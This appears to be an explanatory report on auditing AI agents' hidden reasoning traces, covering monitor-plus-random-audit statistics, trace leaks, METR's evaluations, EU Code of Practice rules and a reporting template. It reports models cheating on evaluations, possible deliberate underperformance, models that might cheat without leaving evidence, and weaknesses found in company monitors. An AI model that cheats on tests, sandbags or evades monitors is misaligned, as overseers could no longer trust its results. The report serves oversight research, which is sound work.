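A monitor can score every run but makes mistakes, while careful readers make fewer mistakes but can cover only a few runs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines the two. Let f be 1 if the monitor flags a run and 0 otherwise. The estimated misconduct rate in N hidden runs, of which the auditor reads n at random, is

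h = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (D − f)

The first sum covers all the hidden runs and the second only the audited ones. This is the doubly robust estimator again, except that the auditor knows each run's chance of selection instead of having to estimate it.

Suppose the developer runs a trace-reading monitor on all 4,000 hidden runs inside its own systems and gives the auditor only the flags. The monitor flags 432 runs (10.8%). In a random sample of 400, the auditor finds 5 cases that the monitor missed and 4 false alarms, a net undercount of 1 in 400. The auditor therefore adds 0.25 percentage points, which brings the estimate for hidden runs to about 11%. The estimated overall rate is again 5.0%, but the 95% interval is narrower, from 4.5% to 5.6%. Without the monitor, the auditor would need to read about 1,300 traces to get the same precision.

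The saving depends on the quality of the monitor. The action monitor from the running example would produce about 22 misses and 18 false alarms in a sample of 400. That is nearly as many errors as cases of misconduct, so its flags would not narrow the interval. A later version of the method gives a weak monitor's flags less weight, which here would help about as much as auditing 100 more traces.

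A developer can't bias this estimate by supplying bad flags, provided it finalizes them before the auditor draws the sample. Bad flags make the correction larger and the confidence interval wider. But the usual interval is unreliable when the auditor finds very few errors. If the monitor made no mistakes in 400 runs, then by the 3/n rule it could still be missing misconduct in up to 0.75% of all hidden runs.

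### Limiting leaks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that outside evaluators might receive into three levels. Raw traces fall in the shallowest level, black-box access, along with ordinary outputs. By this measure, a request for raw traces is modest, because the deeper levels expose activations and other internals that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

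Traces can still leak trade secrets and personal data. A set of 400 traces with 20 blocks of reasoning each would contain about 14 personal details or credentials at the rate Panfilov and colleagues found in public code. An auditor can take several precautions, most of which Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries.

The simplest way to give an auditor access is to have them read the traces on the developer's premises, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry. Companies in other industries use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for such visits. For larger samples, the auditor can instead send a question or a program to a secure query system, which returns only counts or flags and logs everything the auditor opened. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, can run an analysis without revealing the data to the person who wrote the analysis. Charnock and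 colleagues caution that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate. An auditor also can't tell from counts alone whether the program judged the traces correctly, so a person should read at least a small random sample in full.

The auditor's security matters too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. In a later update on its security, METR (2026) put hidden reasoning in the second most sensitive of its four categories of company data and disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made some sensitive model data reachable because METR had accidentally put it in the wrong database. METR believes nobody accessed that data. A developer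 could reasonably cite the second incident as a reason to keep traces on its own servers, but not as a reason to choose which traces the auditor reads there, because random selection exposes no more text than selection by the developer.

### What outside evaluators have had

Most of the public record concerns METR. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three without a developer's involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models.

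In August 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) summarized such answers in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no particular reason to think GPT-5's traces were less monitorable than METR would assume. METR had not independently verified these statements.

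In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, along with a version of the model without its usual safeguards. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, which made its main result almost impossible to interpret. That result is an estimate of how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours. Its confidence interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The result depends on how well METR detected cheating, so a model that cheated without leaving evidence would have looked more capable than it was.

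OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The terms were better in a pilot that METR ran earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and none had the right to approve the public report. But each could redact its own non-public information and could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving that information for release. Silent withdrawal creates a selection problem, because if a company with worrying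 traces had dropped out, readers would not have known that it was missing.

METR staff have also worked inside companies. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and that another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a Redwood Research employee. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for investigations after an incident, METR wants complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run all the models involved.

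None of these published exercises randomly audited customers' use of a model. In its model evaluations, METR read traces from tasks it had set itself, so no runs were hidden from it, but the results describe only how the model behaves on those tasks. A developer that gives an evaluator every trace from a test may still show nobody the traces from ordinary use.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes some of the most specific rules on traces. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who drafted its safety chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

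ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among the safety measures a signatory to the Code of Practice may adopt, alongside filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. Because this measure is optional, it gives outsiders no right to read a model's reasoning. The Code's rules on monitoring models after release go further, committing signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to its chains of thought, if available.

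The Code also requires outside evaluation before release. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that this requirement survived discussions about removing it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators must have "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues criticize as undefined in practice. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

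Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If all five show no misconduct, the true misconduct rate could still be as high as about 45% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 3,000 would be far more informative.

A rule that requires outside evaluation doesn't by itself let the evaluator choose which traces to read. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot currently judge reliably whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than company accounts do. Financial auditors routinely choose which transactions to inspect, and an AI auditor who couldn't choose which traces to read would be in a much weaker position.

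### A standard for reporting

Li and colleagues propose that every safety claim based on reasoning traces should come with a short "licensing statement" of which conclusions the evidence permits. The statement would include the property claimed, the tier of access and the exact text or data examined. It would also list each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, conditionally licensed if at least one is assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

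They illustrate this with the results of their experiment with false expert hints, using the example of a university checking whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Unsupported | 73% of traces mention the expert, but tests did not show that they describe the expert's real influence |
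| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Nobody tested whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported | The monitor classified all 22 cases correctly |

The university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It could assume only provisionally that the answers are based on the stated reasoning, until someone tests that link by editing the traces. It could not present the traces to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answers.

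An "unsupported" label does not imply that the traces are unfaithful, because the test may have been inconclusive. Reports should give the sample size and confidence interval beside "supported", since the same label would cover 22 correct cases and 22,000. METR's summary of OpenAI's assurances already does part of what Li and colleagues want, because it shows which parts of the argument METR took on trust.

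The template covers how the researchers selected their cases, but it was not designed for hidden runs. A report on hidden runs should also state what share of runs were hidden, who chose the visible ones, and the tipping point at which the conclusion would change. The table applies these additions to the running example, the claim that the agent's misconduct rate is below 5%.

| Item | Without an audit | With a random audit of 400 hidden traces |
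|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces of 6,000 runs | Raw traces of 6,400 runs |
| Share of runs still unread | 40% | 36% |
| Who chose the traces | The developer | The developer chose 6,000 and the auditor drew 400 at random |
| Estimated misconduct rate | 2.56% | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.2%) |
| Link from misconduct to the trace | Assumed | Assumed |
| Link from the traces read to the hidden runs | Assumed | Supported |
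| Tipping point | Odds of misconduct 2.5 times as high in hidden runs | None, because the estimate is already at the limit |
| Is the claim licensed? | Conditionally | No |

The share of unread runs hardly changes, but the audit overturns the conclusion. The two cases would look almost the same in a report that gave only the number of traces read.

### Costs and objections

A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words and takes an hour to read, so one person would need ten weeks to read 400 traces and a year and a half to read 3,000. Transcripts as long as those from the Hugging Face attack need AI readers, and people could check a random sample of the AI verdicts to see how far to trust them. Developers also have to spend staff time on security and supervision. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations may delay releases, and suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison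 to reduce the burden.

A more serious limitation is that random audits are poor at finding rare disasters. Ruling out an event that happens once in a million runs would take about 3 million clean traces. The 3/n rule also assumes that runs are independent, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face together. Auditing 3,000 traces from a month without an attack would provide little evidence about the chance of another one. Overseers still need monitors and targeted searches to find these rare events, and can use random audits to measure more common misconduct and check what the monitors miss.

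Some traces may no longer exist by the time of the audit, for example because a developer deleted a customer's data under a privacy agreement. The auditor can't select those runs, so the report should count them as hidden. If the auditor left them out without saying so, the report would cover fewer runs than readers would assume.

Audits could also increase the pressure on developers to train models to write cleaner traces. Giving only vetted auditors access reduces the pressure from public embarrassment, but not from a regulator's limit. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues draw on 25 expert interviews and conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. They recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. The most useful of these for an audit would be the mention rate,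 measured on tasks with known misconduct each time the developer changes the model.
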